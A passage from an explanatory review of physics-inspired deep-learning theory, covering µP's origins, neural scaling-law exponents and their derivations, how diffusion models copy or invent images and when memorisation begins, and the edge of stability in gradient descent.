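The idea of dividing the output by n is older than µP. In 2018 several groups of mathematicians and physicists used it for networks with one hidden layer, treating each network as a large population of interacting particles. Everett and colleagues show that µP and this mean-field parametrisation are equivalent, apart from rounding errors, once the learning rates are adjusted. Simon and colleagues credit the extension to deep networks to Yang and Hu and to a 2020 paper by Geiger and coworkers, whose group had earlier compared training to jamming. Statistical physics contributed more to the later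 work on depth and mixtures of experts, where Bordelon, Cengiz Pehlevan and their coworkers used dynamical mean-field theory. Engineers and experimenters supplied the constants and discovered the role of weight decay.

So statistical physics deserves a substantial share of the credit, but not all of it. If complex systems science is defined narrowly, it deserves very little. Research on the edge of chaos studied one of µP's requirements, that signals keep a stable size at initialisation. But for width alone, the rule that a hidden layer's weights should have variance 1/n goes back to Yann LeCun and colleagues in 1998.

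## Scaling exponents: how fast loss falls with more data

With µP, an engineer can set the learning rate of a large model in advance, but deciding whether to train the model at all requires an estimate of its loss. Language models learn to predict the next *token*, which is a word or word fragment. Their loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, so a loss of 2 corresponds to a typical probability of about 14%. Over a wide range, the test loss of well-trained models follows

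L(D) = E + B/D^α

where D is the number of training tokens and E, B and α are constants. E is the *irreducible loss*, which remains however much data the model gets, because nobody can predict text perfectly. The rest is the *reducible loss*, and α is the scaling exponent. If α is 1/3, eight times as much data halves the reducible loss. If α is 0.1, halving it takes about a thousand times as much. Similar formulas hold for the number of parameters and the amount of computation, and researchers call them all *neural scaling laws*.

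Researchers can measure the exponent α on small models and extend the curve to a large one without any theory. Deriving α before training any model is much harder, and would show that they understand where the law comes from.

### Extending a measured curve

In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI measured scaling laws for language models, with an exponent of 0.095 for data and 0.076 for parameters. Kaplan is a physicist, but the curves came from experiments, not from a physical theory. Simon and colleagues compare scaling laws to the laws of Kepler and Boyle, which also began as patterns in measurements.

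Engineers soon used these curves to decide how large a model to train and on how much data. Training takes about 6ND arithmetic operations, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens, so with a fixed amount of computation, a larger model must be trained on less data. Kaplan's curves imply that ten times more computation should go toward 5.4 times as many parameters and 1.9 times as many tokens. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind concluded that both should grow by a factor of about 3.2. They used their curves to design Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, which outperformed an earlier DeepMind model that was four times its size and had taken about as much computation to train. In 2023 OpenAI reported that it had predicted GPT-4's final loss from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the computation.

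These extrapolations count as forecasts, and they are the baseline that a theory of the exponents has to beat.

Fitted scaling exponents can depend on which parameters are counted. Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026), in *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, reproduced the disagreement between Kaplan and Hoffmann using transformers with only two layers. When they counted the embedding parameters, the best model size and the best amount of data grew with compute at nearly the same rate, as Hoffmann had found. When they left those parameters out, the best model size grew much faster than the best amount of data, as Kaplan had found.

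Leaving out the irreducible loss, E, distorts the exponent even more. When Barkeshli and colleagues refitted Hoffmann's measurements, they got E = 1.82, B = 2,144 and α = 0.37. For a very large model, this formula gives a loss of 2.88 at one billion tokens, 2.27 at ten billion and 2.01 at a hundred billion. If E is ignored, a straight line on a log-log plot of these losses against tokens gives an exponent of 0.10 between one and ten billion tokens, and 0.05 between ten and a hundred billion. Kaplan's formula had no E, which helps to explain its low exponents.

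Even with E included, the data exponent depends on the fitting method. Hoffmann's own fit gave an exponent of 0.28, which would leave 52% of the reducible loss after a tenfold increase in data, compared with 43% for an exponent of 0.37. Barkeshli and colleagues also fitted a separate curve for each model size, which made the squared error about six times smaller and gave data exponents from roughly 0.3 to 0.6. There is therefore no single agreed exponent for a theory to predict.

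### Dimension, skills and superposition

Sharma and Kaplan (2020), in *A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold*, traced the exponent to d, the number of independent ways in which the data vary. A photograph has thousands of pixels, but a network may need only a few dozen quantities to describe what matters in it. If a network with N parameters divides the d-dimensional space into about N cells and fits a linear function in each, halving the cell width takes about 2^d times as many parameters. The error of a linear fit shrinks with the square of the cell width, and the loss shrinks with the square of the error, so the reducible loss is proportional to N^(−4/d). Doubling the parameters halves the reducible loss if d is 4, but reduces it by only 7% if d is 40.

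To test this, Sharma and Kaplan estimated d from the distances between neighbouring points in the last hidden layer of trained networks. For students learning from random teachers with 2 to 19 inputs, 4/α was close to d. They then added the outputs of two teachers, one with three inputs and one with six. The combined data had about nine dimensions, but a student could learn the two parts separately, so the theory predicted the same exponent as for the six-dimensional part alone. The experiment confirmed this, which is good evidence for the mechanism in small networks.

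The theory also matched a simple image classifier on CIFAR-10, but it did not predict the exponent for language. Kaplan's value of 0.076 requires d to be about 53, whereas Sharma and Kaplan measured more than 90 in a small GPT-2 model. They had argued that 4/d is only a lower limit on the exponent when the data have extra structure. The measurement is consistent with that limit, but the limit is of little use for forecasting. If the exponent for parameters is really about 0.35, as in the refit of Hoffmann's data, d would have to be about 11, which is much further from the measured value.

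*Explaining Neural Scaling Laws* (Bahri, Dyer and colleagues, 2021) extended the argument to the amount of data, D, and found a case in which the exponent does not depend on the dataset. If the model is small and the dataset is already large, the loss approaches its final value in proportion to 1/D, because random differences between training sets average out. Experiments with several kinds of deep network matched this prediction. It has no fitted constants, but it applies where the model's size is the main limit and more data bring little improvement. With a large enough model, the exponent should be proportional to 1/d. Bahri and colleagues confirmed this for random teachers, but called the relation "less clear" for standard image datasets.

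In 2023 Eric Michaud and colleagues derived the exponents from skills instead of dimensions. They assumed that a model learns separate skills, starting with the most common, and that the k-th most common skill has a frequency proportional to k^(−a), where a is greater than 1. A model with room for n skills doesn't learn the rarer ones, whose total frequency is proportional to n^(−(a−1)), so the exponent for model size is a − 1. A training set of D tokens contains the k-th skill about D k^(−a) times. If learning a skill takes a fixed number of examples, the model learns about D^(1/a) skills, and the exponent for data is (a − 1)/a.

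Measuring *a* is hard because nobody has a list of a language model's skills. Dębowski (2025), in *From Zipf's Law to Neural Scaling through Heaps' Law and Hilberg's Hypothesis*, used an estimate based on how information grows with the length of a text, which corresponds to *a* = 1.25. The formulas then give exponents of 0.25 for parameters and 0.20 for data, far above Kaplan's 0.076 and 0.095. Dębowski notes that measured exponents vary so much between studies that a theory of this kind probably cannot explain them all.

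*Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (Brill, 2024) connects the two approaches through percolation, a standard model of criticality in which random links join points into clusters. Near the critical point, the data can form either many separate clusters, which act like skills, or one dominant cluster, which acts like a continuous space with a certain dimension. Brill tested the theory on data simulated from percolation and only suggested ways to apply it to language. Research on criticality has thus produced a possible explanation of scaling laws, but no exponent for a real language model.

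Yizhou Liu and colleagues proposed in 2025 that the exponent for model width comes from *superposition*, in which a layer stores more features than it has dimensions. If each feature is a direction in a space of m dimensions, the directions cannot all be at right angles, so they interfere. Two random directions have an average squared overlap of 1/m, so the resulting loss should halve when the width doubles. Liu and Gore (2026) explain in *Neural Scaling Universality* that this exponent of 1 holds for a wide range of feature frequencies. However, it applies to model width, not the amount of data.

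### An exponent from the statistics of text

*Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026) obtains the data exponent of a trained language model from measurements of text, which none of the theories above does. The derivation is based on how far back in a text a model can learn to use context.

To use a token that appeared n places earlier, a model must detect that the earlier token affects which token comes next. The correlation between two tokens, such as "rain" and "umbrella", is how often "umbrella" appears exactly n places after "rain", minus the frequency expected if the two were unrelated. The matrix C(n) contains these correlations for every pair of tokens, and its largest singular value measures the strongest correlation at that distance. Cagnetta and colleagues found that this value falls roughly as n^(−β).

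A model sees only P training tokens, and random error in the counts is proportional to 1/√P. It can therefore detect correlations up to the distance n* at which n^(−β) has fallen to about 1/√P:

n*(P) ∝ P^(1/(2β))

This is the usable context, and it grows with the amount of data.

The other quantity is the *conditional entropy* H_n, the lowest average loss that any predictor could reach from the previous n tokens. More context can only help, so H_n falls as n grows. Cagnetta and colleagues assumed that it approaches its final value as a power law:

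H_n − H_∞ ∝ n^(−γ)

If the model makes good use of the tokens within n* and none of those further back, its loss is close to the conditional entropy at n*. Substituting the first formula into the second gives

L(P) − H_∞ ∝ P^(−γ/(2β)), so α = γ/(2β)

Wolfgang Hilberg proposed a version of the assumption about entropy in 1990, based on Claude Shannon's early measurements of English. Dębowski reports that physicists who studied complex systems did most of the work of developing it.

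Cagnetta and colleagues measured β and γ on TinyStories, a collection of short stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles. They then trained GPT-2-style models on both, using training sets of many sizes, and LLaMA-style models on TinyStories. For each training set, they tuned the settings and checked whether a larger model would do better, so that data was the main limit on the loss. The table gives their results for the GPT-2-style models and what the formulas imply for a tenfold increase in data.

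| | TinyStories | WikiText |
|---|---|---|
| β, decay of correlations | 0.88 ± 0.06 | 0.94 ± 0.16 |
| γ, decay of entropy | 0.325 ± 0.003 | 0.265 ± 0.016 |
| Predicted α | 0.185 ± 0.013 | 0.141 ± 0.025 |
| Measured α, five smallest training sets | 0.177 to 0.195 | 0.132 to 0.155 |
| Measured α, twelve (TinyStories) or eight (WikiText) sets | 0.149 to 0.175 | 0.147 to 0.161 |
| Growth of usable context with ten times the data | 3.7-fold | 3.4-fold |
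| Reducible loss left with ten times the data | 65% | 72% |

The predicted and measured exponents agree well at first, but on TinyStories the measured value falls as the fit includes larger training sets, until it barely overlaps the prediction. Cagnetta and colleagues expected the formula to fail once the usable context approaches the longest passage the model can process at once, because more data cannot extend the context beyond that limit.

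The theory also predicts how the loss at each context length falls with more data. Let L_n(P) be the loss when a model trained on P tokens predicts from the n previous tokens. For each n, this loss should fall as P grows and level off near H_n once there is enough training text to detect correlations at distance n. The number of tokens needed is proportional to n^(2β). Dividing P by n^(2β) and multiplying the loss by n^γ should make the curves for different n coincide. Physicists call this a *scaling collapse* and use it as a standard test in the study of phase transitions.

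The curves collapsed for the GPT-2-style models on both collections, and the match became visibly worse when Cagnetta and colleagues moved β outside its measured range. Part of this agreement was guaranteed, because they had measured γ from how the loss at the largest P varied with n. The horizontal alignment is stronger evidence, because they measured β by counting tokens, without using a neural network.

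For the LLaMA-style models, the curves matched best with β near 0.65 instead of 0.88. With β at 0.65, the formula predicts an exponent of 0.25, but the total loss of these models still fell with an exponent compatible with 0.185. The two tests therefore support different values of β for this architecture, and Cagnetta and colleagues did not explain the discrepancy.

The derivation also requires models to learn quickly how to use the tokens within their usable context. Cagnetta and colleagues checked this for the GPT-2-style models on TinyStories, using contexts of up to 12 tokens. At each context length, the loss approached its final value faster than the overall loss did, as the theory requires. They expect the assumption to fail for shallow networks and kernel methods, which would need far more data to learn from long contexts.

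### Does the theory have no free parameters?

Cagnetta and colleagues describe their formula as having no free parameters, and they adjusted nothing to get the right α, but one of the formula's two inputs came from trained models. The number of possible passages grows exponentially with their length, so nobody can measure H_n for long contexts by counting. Cagnetta and colleagues instead trained a model on the largest available dataset and used its losses as estimates of H_n.

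Their results support the claim that γ is a property of the text rather than the model. Several kinds of transformer gave consistent values, and so did Mamba, which has a different architecture, and infini-gram, which predicts tokens by looking up matching passages in a large text. But if an engineer needs the largest training run to measure γ, the forecast comes too late. It would be more useful if γ could be measured on a small dataset, which is plausible because the loss for short contexts settles early.

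For WikiText, the losses had settled only for the shortest contexts, so the estimate of γ is based on three points. The correlations in WikiText follow two different power laws, and Cagnetta and colleagues used the one for distances up to 32 tokens because the usable context fell in that range. The table gives one standard error for each prediction. The two predictions differ by 0.044, about 1.6 times their combined error, so the experiment does not firmly establish that the theory can distinguish one collection of text from another.

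The derivation includes an irreducible loss, H_∞, but Cagnetta and colleagues did not subtract it when they fitted either γ or α. Because the prediction and the measurement share this simplification, they could agree even if the irreducible loss is substantial. In that case, the 65% and 72% would describe the total loss over the tested range, and both true exponents would be higher. It is also unknown whether the power law for entropy continues to much longer contexts. *Repeated Sequences Reveal Gaps between Large Language Models and Natural Language* (2026) points out that entropy estimates converge so slowly that the observed scaling may be an effect of limited text length.

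The usable context in these experiments reached only a few tens of tokens, or a few sentences. Commercial models train on trillions of tokens and can read more than 100,000 at once. Nobody has yet tested whether the same mechanism sets the scaling exponents of these larger models.

Despite those limits, the result is a forecast, and it is closer to real language models than the earlier derivations. It has not replaced extrapolation. An engineer can train a few small models to measure α directly, without estimating β or γ, and can also fit the constants E and B, which the theory does not provide. A derived exponent would be more useful for comparing datasets before anyone trains on them, if γ were easy to measure.

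### Power laws without power-law data

Cagnetta and colleagues derived a power law in the loss from two power laws in the text. Barkeshli and colleagues showed that a power law in the loss can arise even when the data contain none. They generated sequences by random walks on a network of about 8,000 nodes and 50,000 randomly placed links, and trained two-layer transformers to predict the next node. Neither the network nor the walks contained a power law, and correlations along a walk died out exponentially. Yet the loss fell as a power law as data or parameters increased, with exponents of about 0.75 for data and 1.03 for parameters. Compared with the power-law fit, the best exponential fit had a squared error about 24 times larger for data and seven times larger for parameters.

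In such a walk, only the current node helps predict the next one, so a longer context doesn't improve predictions. The mechanism of Cagnetta and colleagues therefore cannot explain this power law. It could still be the right explanation for language, since different processes can produce power laws.

In a second experiment, which bears more directly on language, Barkeshli and colleagues generated simplified text in which each token depended only on the one before it, and more realistic text from small transformers. The parameter exponent fell from about 0.98 for the simplest text to about 0.50 for the output of a two-layer transformer. The data exponent stayed near 0.5 throughout and was also about 0.5 for real web text. If growth in the usable context determined the data exponent, text with a useful context of one token should have had a different one.

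But the two groups measured slightly different things. Barkeshli and colleagues held the model size fixed, trained for one pass through the data and included the irreducible loss in their fits. Cagnetta and colleagues looked for the best model size, trained for many passes and did not subtract the irreducible loss. Applying both methods to the same text would show how much of the disagreement comes from the fits.

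Liu and Gore offer another explanation, in which the data exponent is 1/3 for language models generally. A language model turns its outputs into probabilities with the *softmax* function. As the model becomes confident about the next token, further increases in its outputs change the probabilities less, and the gradient shrinks. According to their theory, this makes the loss fall in inverse proportion to the cube root of training time, after accounting for the learning rate. In a single pass through the data, more tokens mean more training steps, so the exponent for data is also 1/3.

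Liu and Gore fitted four public Pythia models without fixing this exponent and found values between 0.31 and 0.37. The two published fits to Hoffmann's data, 0.28 and 0.37, lie on either side of 1/3. These results were available beforehand, so the agreement is a retrodiction. Liu and Gore suggest that Cagnetta's lower exponents describe an early stage of training, when the model's predictions are still uncertain. Training on repeated text could help decide between the two accounts. If the number of steps matters most, extra passes through a large and varied dataset should lower the loss about as much as new text does.

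Simon and colleagues conclude that no framework can yet predict the exponents robustly in realistic settings, although they cite Cagnetta and colleagues' work as progress. They add that the observed exponents do not look like simple fractions, which is hard to reconcile with a universal value of 1/3. According to *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026), mathematicians have proved scaling laws for linear regression and some shallow networks, but not for transformers. In *Exact Scaling Laws for a Random-Features Bigram Model*, Enoch and Dohmatob (2026) derived the loss of a toy language model that predicts each word from the previous one, and their result matched measurements on two text collections. It describes the effect of model width, but not how a full transformer improves with data.

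### From loss to abilities

An accurate forecast of the loss would not be enough to determine what a model can do, because the loss is an average over all tokens, and most of them are ordinary words. Suppose the average loss is 2, and one token in 10,000 is the answer to a sum. If the model learns arithmetic and its loss on those tokens drops from 5 to 0.1, the average falls by only about 0.0005. None of the forecasts above is accurate enough to reveal a change that small, and slightly better spelling could produce the same change.

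Michaud's theory connects loss to skills, but to forecast a particular ability with it, one would need to know how often that skill occurs in the training text and how many examples a model needs to learn it. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) stresses that the established scaling laws concern aggregate loss. Simon and colleagues place abilities and goals at a separate level of study, comparable to psychology, and expect a physics-like theory of training to be furthest from that level. Companies also train language models further after they learn to predict text, which can change their behaviour in ways that the original loss does not measure. Some abilities also seem to appear suddenly while the loss falls smoothly. A developer who wants to know whether the next model will be able to break into computer systems therefore has to test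 for that ability directly.

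## Image generators: when they copy and what they invent

It is hard to infer a language model's abilities from its loss. In an image generator, a lower training loss can even make the model less useful, because a model with the lowest possible loss would only copy its training images. Most image generators are *diffusion models*. Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, Surya Ganguli and two colleagues introduced the method in 2015, drawing on the physics of systems out of equilibrium. Physicists have since tried to explain why these models usually produce new images and to predict when they copy training images.

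### From noise to image

To train a diffusion model, a program takes a training image a and adds noise to it:

x = e^(−t) a + √v × noise, where v = 1 − e^(−2t)

The noise is an independent standard Gaussian number for every pixel value, and t sets the amount. At t = 0, x is the original image. At t = 3, the image has 5% of its original strength and x is almost pure noise. The network receives x and t and learns to estimate the noise by minimizing the squared error. To generate an image, the program starts from pure noise and repeatedly removes a little of the estimated noise until t reaches zero.

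Many combinations of image and noise could have produced the same x. The squared error is lowest when the network outputs the average of all the possible noises, weighted by how probable each one is. But a training set has only n images, so there are only n possibilities. Training image a_k gets a weight

w_k proportional to exp( −|x − e^(−t) a_k|² / 2v )

If the squared distances from x to two faded training images differ by 10v, the nearer image gets about 150 times the weight of the other, so the next step moves x closer to it. Meanwhile v shrinks. If v halves while the difference stays the same, the ratio rises to about 22,000. One training image soon has all the weight, and x ends as an exact copy of it. Anything original in a diffusion model's output must therefore come from its failure to reach its training objective.

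### Mosaics of training patches

In *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models*, Kamb and Ganguli (2024) calculated what a convolutional network would do if it came as close to that objective as its architecture allows. They imposed two constraints. Under *locality*, the output at each pixel depends only on a square patch around it. Under *translation equivariance*, the network processes a patch the same way wherever it is in the image.

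Among all functions that obey both constraints, the one with the lowest squared error has a simple formula. For a pixel at the centre of a noisy patch X,

estimated clean pixel = sum over all training patches of w_k × (centre pixel of patch k)

w_k proportional to exp( −|X − e^(−t) patch k|² / 2v )

These are the weights of the perfect model with patches instead of whole images. The sum includes patches from every position in every training image.

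Equivariance alone would let the model produce only shifted copies of training images, and locality alone would let it combine pieces of different images only in their original places. With both, it can put any piece anywhere. Kamb and Ganguli proved that when this model's generation process settles, every pixel equals the centre of the training patch that best matches its surroundings. If the training set is one all-black and one all-white image, and patches are 3 × 3 pixels, the model can produce any black-and-white pattern in which each pixel has the majority colour of its own patch. An enormous number of new images meet this condition, including stripes two pixels wide.

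To test the formula, Kamb and Ganguli trained two kinds of convolutional network, a small ResNet and a U-Net, on 32 × 32-pixel images. They gave the formula and each network the same starting noise and compared the two finished images pixel by pixel. The table shows the median r², the squared correlation, over 100 images. The baseline is the perfect model, which always copies.

| Training images | ResNet: patch formula | ResNet: baseline | U-Net: patch formula | U-Net: baseline |
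|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 0.94 | 0.61 | 0.89 | 0.70 |
| FashionMNIST (clothes) | 0.94 | 0.68 | 0.93 | 0.80 |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 0.95 | 0.42 | 0.90 | 0.41 |
| CelebA (faces) | 0.96 | 0.47 | 0.90 | 0.55 |

CIFAR-10 is the most convincing case, because copying explains so little there. For the U-Net on faces, the figure of 0.90 comes from a version of the formula without equivariance, and the standard version reached 0.85. This U-Net can use the whole image, including its borders, to determine each pixel's position, which helps with faces because eyes and mouths are always in similar places. The figures also depend on the number of steps used to generate an image, which was 150 for the networks and 20 for the formula. When both took 20, the CIFAR-10 results fell to 0.90 for the ResNet and 0.82 for the U-Net, and Kamb and Ganguli had no explanation for the drop.

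They did calibrate one quantity, the width of the patch, which shrinks as the image forms, down to 3 × 3 pixels in the last steps. For each step, they tried several widths on a separate set of runs and chose the one where the formula's output best matched the trained network's. They had no way to calculate the widths in advance, so nobody can use the formula to forecast images until the network has been trained. The finished images still count as forecasts, because one width per step cannot encode the thousands of pixel values in each of 100 images.

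The formula also accounts for image generators' well-known fault of drawing the wrong number of limbs. Late in the process, the patches are less than about five pixels wide, so each trouser leg takes shape without influence from the others. The formula and the networks produced the same three-legged trousers from the same noise. The explanation of the fault is a retrodiction, because the fault was already known.

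Most modern image generators also use *attention*, which violates locality by letting every part of an image influence every other part. Kamb and Ganguli tested a public U-Net with attention, trained on CIFAR-10, reusing the patch widths from their ResNet. The median r² was 0.77, compared with 0.48 for the baseline. The network often seemed to have turned the formula's mosaic into a recognisable object, but some of its images looked little like the mosaic.

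Researchers disagree about where locality comes from. *Geometry and Stochastic Analysis of Flow and Diffusion Models* (2026), a survey, reports that it can come from the statistics of the images without being imposed by the architecture. The Wiener filter, the best linear method of removing noise given the correlations between pixels, predicts trained networks' outputs better than several more elaborate formulas. Adding this data-derived locality to Kamb and Ganguli's formula gives the most accurate theory so far, and might remove the need to calibrate patch widths on a trained network.

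The theory has been harder to extend to text. *A Boltzmann Kernel for Discrete Diffusion* (2026) derives a version for models that replace symbols at random, but finds that the same approach is not enough for models that mask symbols, which are more popular for text.

### Committing to a class, then to one image

Biroli, Bonnaire and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamical Regimes of Diffusion Models*, used the physics of glasses to study when a perfectly trained model's output becomes determined during generation. They found two transitions. The first, which they call *speciation*, fixes the image's class, such as panda or seashore. The second, *collapse*, fixes which training image the model will reproduce.

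The time of speciation follows from a comparison of two variances. Let Λ be the variance of the training images along their principal component, the direction in which they differ most. After noising, the images contribute Λe^(−2t) to the variance in that direction and the noise contributes about 1. While the noise is larger, the classes are indistinguishable. The two are equal at

t_S = ½ ln Λ

Biroli and colleagues trained networks on five sets of images, each with two classes. They interrupted generation at time t, made two copies of the unfinished image, and let each copy continue with different random noise. The two copies would end in the same class half the time if the class was still undecided at time t, and every time if it was already settled.

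| Training images | Λ | Predicted t_S |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, 16 × 16 pixels | 3.05 | 0.56 |
| MNIST | 7.66 | 1.02 |
| ImageNet, 32 × 32 pixels | 12.11 | 1.25 |
| CIFAR-10 | 16.72 | 1.41 |
| LSUN, 64 × 64 pixels | 60.52 | 2.05 |

Agreement between the copies rose from 50% to nearly 100% around the predicted time in every set, and the five curves looked very similar once time was divided by t_S. The predicted time is a forecast because Λ comes from the training images alone. Its precision is limited because setting the two variances equal is a convention, and another ratio near 1 would have worked as well. Other researchers had already noticed that the class is decided in a limited part of the process, and the formula added how the timing of that part depends on the data.

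Much larger models show the same transition. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Concurrence of Symmetry Breaking and Nonlocality Phase Transitions in Diffusion Models*, studied DiT-XL, which draws a requested class of object, and Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, which draws from a text prompt. On a scale from 0 (a clean image) to 1 (pure noise), the class became fixed near 0.5 in DiT-XL and very close to 1 in Stable Diffusion. They found these points by experiment, not by calculating them from the data. When DiT-XL received the label "golden retriever" only between 0.7 and 0.2, it still drew a recognisable dog. Withholding the label in that interval and supplying it everywhere else gave a much worse result. Distant parts of the image also most need to influence one another during this interval. With attention restricted to nearby regions throughout, DiT-XL drew a patchwork of small dogs, much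 like Kamb and Ganguli's mosaics. A developer could save computation by using full attention only in that interval.

Collapse depends on how crowded the space of images is. At time t, noise spreads each training image into a ball. While the balls overlap enough to fill the region that real images would occupy, x cannot be traced to one training image. As t falls, the balls shrink and separate. For data in Gaussian clusters with d numbers per image and variance σ² within each cluster, this happens at

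t_C = ½ ln( 1 + σ²/(n^(2/d) − 1) )

For 50,000 colour images of 32 × 32 pixels, d is 3,072 and t_C is about 2.5 if σ² is 1. At that time the image has only 8% of its original strength, so a perfect model would settle on one training example almost at the start. A hundred thousand times as many images would lower t_C only to 2.1, and lowering it to 0.1 would take more than 10^1,100 images. Real images vary less freely than these clusters, but no realistic dataset would stop a perfect model from copying.

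For real images, Biroli and colleagues replaced this formula with an estimate of the data's entropy. The estimate agreed well with the collapse they measured in trained networks, again without fitted constants. But to get networks that memorised well enough, they had to train on just 200 images for LSUN and 2,000 for ImageNet. *Dynamical Regimes of Discrete Diffusion Models* (2026) finds both transitions, under the same criteria, in models of discrete data.

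### How long training takes to produce copies

Ordinary diffusion models are far from perfect in this sense, partly because their training stops early. Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize*, trained U-Nets with 4 million parameters on between 128 and 32,768 CelebA faces, in greyscale at 32 × 32 pixels. At intervals during training they generated 10,000 images. They counted an image as a copy if its distance to the nearest training image was less than a third of its distance to the second nearest.

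Image quality levelled off after about 100,000 training steps, whatever the size of the training set. Copying began after about 300 steps per training image, which is 300,000 steps for 1,000 images and nearly 10 million for 32,768. Between these two points, the network produced good images that were not copies. At these rates, the interval disappears with fewer than about 330 training images.

Bonnaire and colleagues found that the training time before copying began was still proportional to the number of images when they used the whole training set at every step, so that each network had seen every image equally often. This ruled out the explanation that copying starts later with more images because the network sees each one less often. Doubling the network's width halved both the time it took to produce good images and the time before it began copying.

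Favero, Sclocchi and Wyart (2025), in *Bigger Isn't Always Memorizing*, found the same law independently and explained it with kernel regression, in which the time to learn a component is inversely proportional to its eigenvalue. At low noise, the function a perfect model computes has a smooth part, which would be nearly the same for any training set, and a sharp feature around each training image. Each sharp feature covers only 1/n of the data, so its eigenvalue is proportional to 1/n and its learning time is proportional to n. The eigenvalues of the smooth part do not depend on n. Bonnaire and colleagues used the replica method to reach a similar conclusion for a network with a fixed random first layer.

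Both groups used the theory to explain their measurements, so it is a retrodiction, and the figure of 300 steps comes from experiment. Favero and colleagues also made a forecast. They fitted a power law to when copying began in networks trained on at most 2,048 CIFAR-10 images, then extended it to 16,384 images. The result was within 12% of the measured time. The same extrapolation could have been made without the theory, but the theory gives a reason to expect the power law to hold for larger training sets.

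Bonnaire and colleagues describe this account as complementary to Kamb and Ganguli's, in which the architecture prevents copying however long training lasts. They expect architecture to take over the role of preventing copying once the training set is too large for the network to memorise.

### Preventing copies in practice

A developer worried about copying private or copyrighted images can use the linear law to decide when to stop training. They train on a few small subsets, record when copying begins, and extend the line to the full dataset. They have to measure the constant again for each training algorithm. The CelebA experiments used a form of stochastic gradient descent, and when Bonnaire and colleagues tried Adam on artificial data, good samples and copies both appeared after far fewer steps. Developers can also watch the loss on held-out images, which starts to rise before copies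 appear. Favero and colleagues trained a network with about 500 million parameters on 16,384 CIFAR-10 images, and when they stopped at that point, it produced good images and no copies.

Stopping early works less well when data are scarce. Favero and colleagues trained two networks on separate sets of 2,048 faces. Until copying began, the networks produced nearly identical images from the same noise, so no individual's photograph had much influence on them. But some of the generated faces were incoherent, because the networks had not yet learned how the parts of a face fit together. Experiments with an artificial grammar showed why more training would not have helped. With too few examples, the network learned the local rules first and got the overall structure right only when it began to copy.

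The closest test on a large text-to-image model used Stable Diffusion 2.1, which had already been trained on about two billion images. Favero and colleagues trained it further on up to 8,192 more. The training time before memorisation began was again proportional to the number of new images. After 8,192 steps on the largest set, the generated images were about as varied as the dataset. After 262,144 steps, their similarity to the nearest training image had doubled, and some were recognisable copies. This supports early stopping for developers who adapt an existing model to a small private collection. None of these groups tested the law on the original training of such a model, which uses several hundred thousand times more images.

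Large datasets collected from the web also contain many duplicates, which the simple law does not account for. The kernel argument implies that an image that appears 100 times should be learned about 100 times sooner. At the CelebA rate, a network trained on 32,768 images would begin to copy that image after about 98,000 steps, just as good images first appear. This estimate is inferred from the theory, not measured, but duplication is a known cause of copying. *Filtering Memorization from Parameter-Space in Diffusion Models* (2026) lists it along with dataset size and model capacity. A developer should therefore remove duplicates before relying on a stopping time.

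The theories also leave out the text prompt. *Memorization In Stable Diffusion Is Unexpectedly Driven by CLIP Embeddings* (2026) traces copying partly to how Stable Diffusion encodes prompts. The software fills the unused space after a short prompt with nearly identical entries, which strengthen one another and make copying more likely. Changing how the model handles these entries suppresses copying without retraining. *Steering Away from Memorization* (2026) also intervenes during generation, and tests its method on several versions of Stable Diffusion. The larger SDXL model had so few confirmed cases of copying that the researchers had to create test cases by training it on 51 pairs of prompts and images.

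## Self-organisation: curvature during training and heavy-tailed weights

Some features of a network settle at particular values during training although nobody chose those values, as researchers in the self-organisation tradition would expect. The two most closely studied are the curvature of the loss and the statistics of the weight matrices.

### The edge of stability

*Sharpness* is the largest curvature of the training loss at the network's current weights, or the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian. Its importance is easiest to see with a single weight x and the loss ½Sx², whose sharpness is S everywhere. The gradient is Sx, so one step of gradient descent gives

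x(next) = x − ηSx = (1 − ηS) x

Suppose the learning rate η is 0.02. If S is 90, each step multiplies x by −0.8, so x jumps to the other side of the minimum but lands closer to it. If S is 110, the factor is −1.2, so x lands farther away each time, and after 50 steps it is about 9,000 times as large. x grows whenever S is above 2/η, which is 100 here.

A network's loss is not quadratic, so its sharpness changes as the weights move. In *How SGD Selects the Global Minima in Over-parameterized Learning*, Wu, Ma and E (2018) applied the same reasoning to the points where training can converge, and concluded that the final sharpness cannot exceed 2/η. They tested this on small networks trained on 1,000 images with full-batch gradient descent, which uses the whole training set at every step.

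| Learning rate η | Upper limit 2/η | Final sharpness, FashionMNIST | Final sharpness, CIFAR-10 (two classes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 200 | 53.5 | 198.9 |
| 0.05 | 40 | 39.3 | 39.8 |
| 0.1 | 20 | 19.6 | 19.8 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 3.9 | 3.6 |
| 1 | 2 | 1.9 | training diverged |
| 5 | 0.4 | 0.4 | training diverged |

The theory only required the sharpness to stay below the limit, but nearly every network ended up right at it. Flatter solutions existed, since training at higher learning rates reached them. Wu and colleagues guessed that sharp minima are more common than flat ones.

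Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, found a different reason by measuring the sharpness throughout training. The sharpness tended to rise while it was below 2/η, which they called *progressive sharpening*, and then hovered at or slightly above that value. Once it was there, the loss went up and down from step to step but kept falling over longer periods. They named this regime the *edge of stability*. It is not directly connected to the edge of chaos, which concerns signals passing through layers.

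They saw the same pattern in fully connected and convolutional networks, a transformer trained on Wikipedia text, and three standard image classifiers. When they cut the learning rate from 2/200 to 2/300 partway through training, the sharpness rose again until it reached the new threshold.

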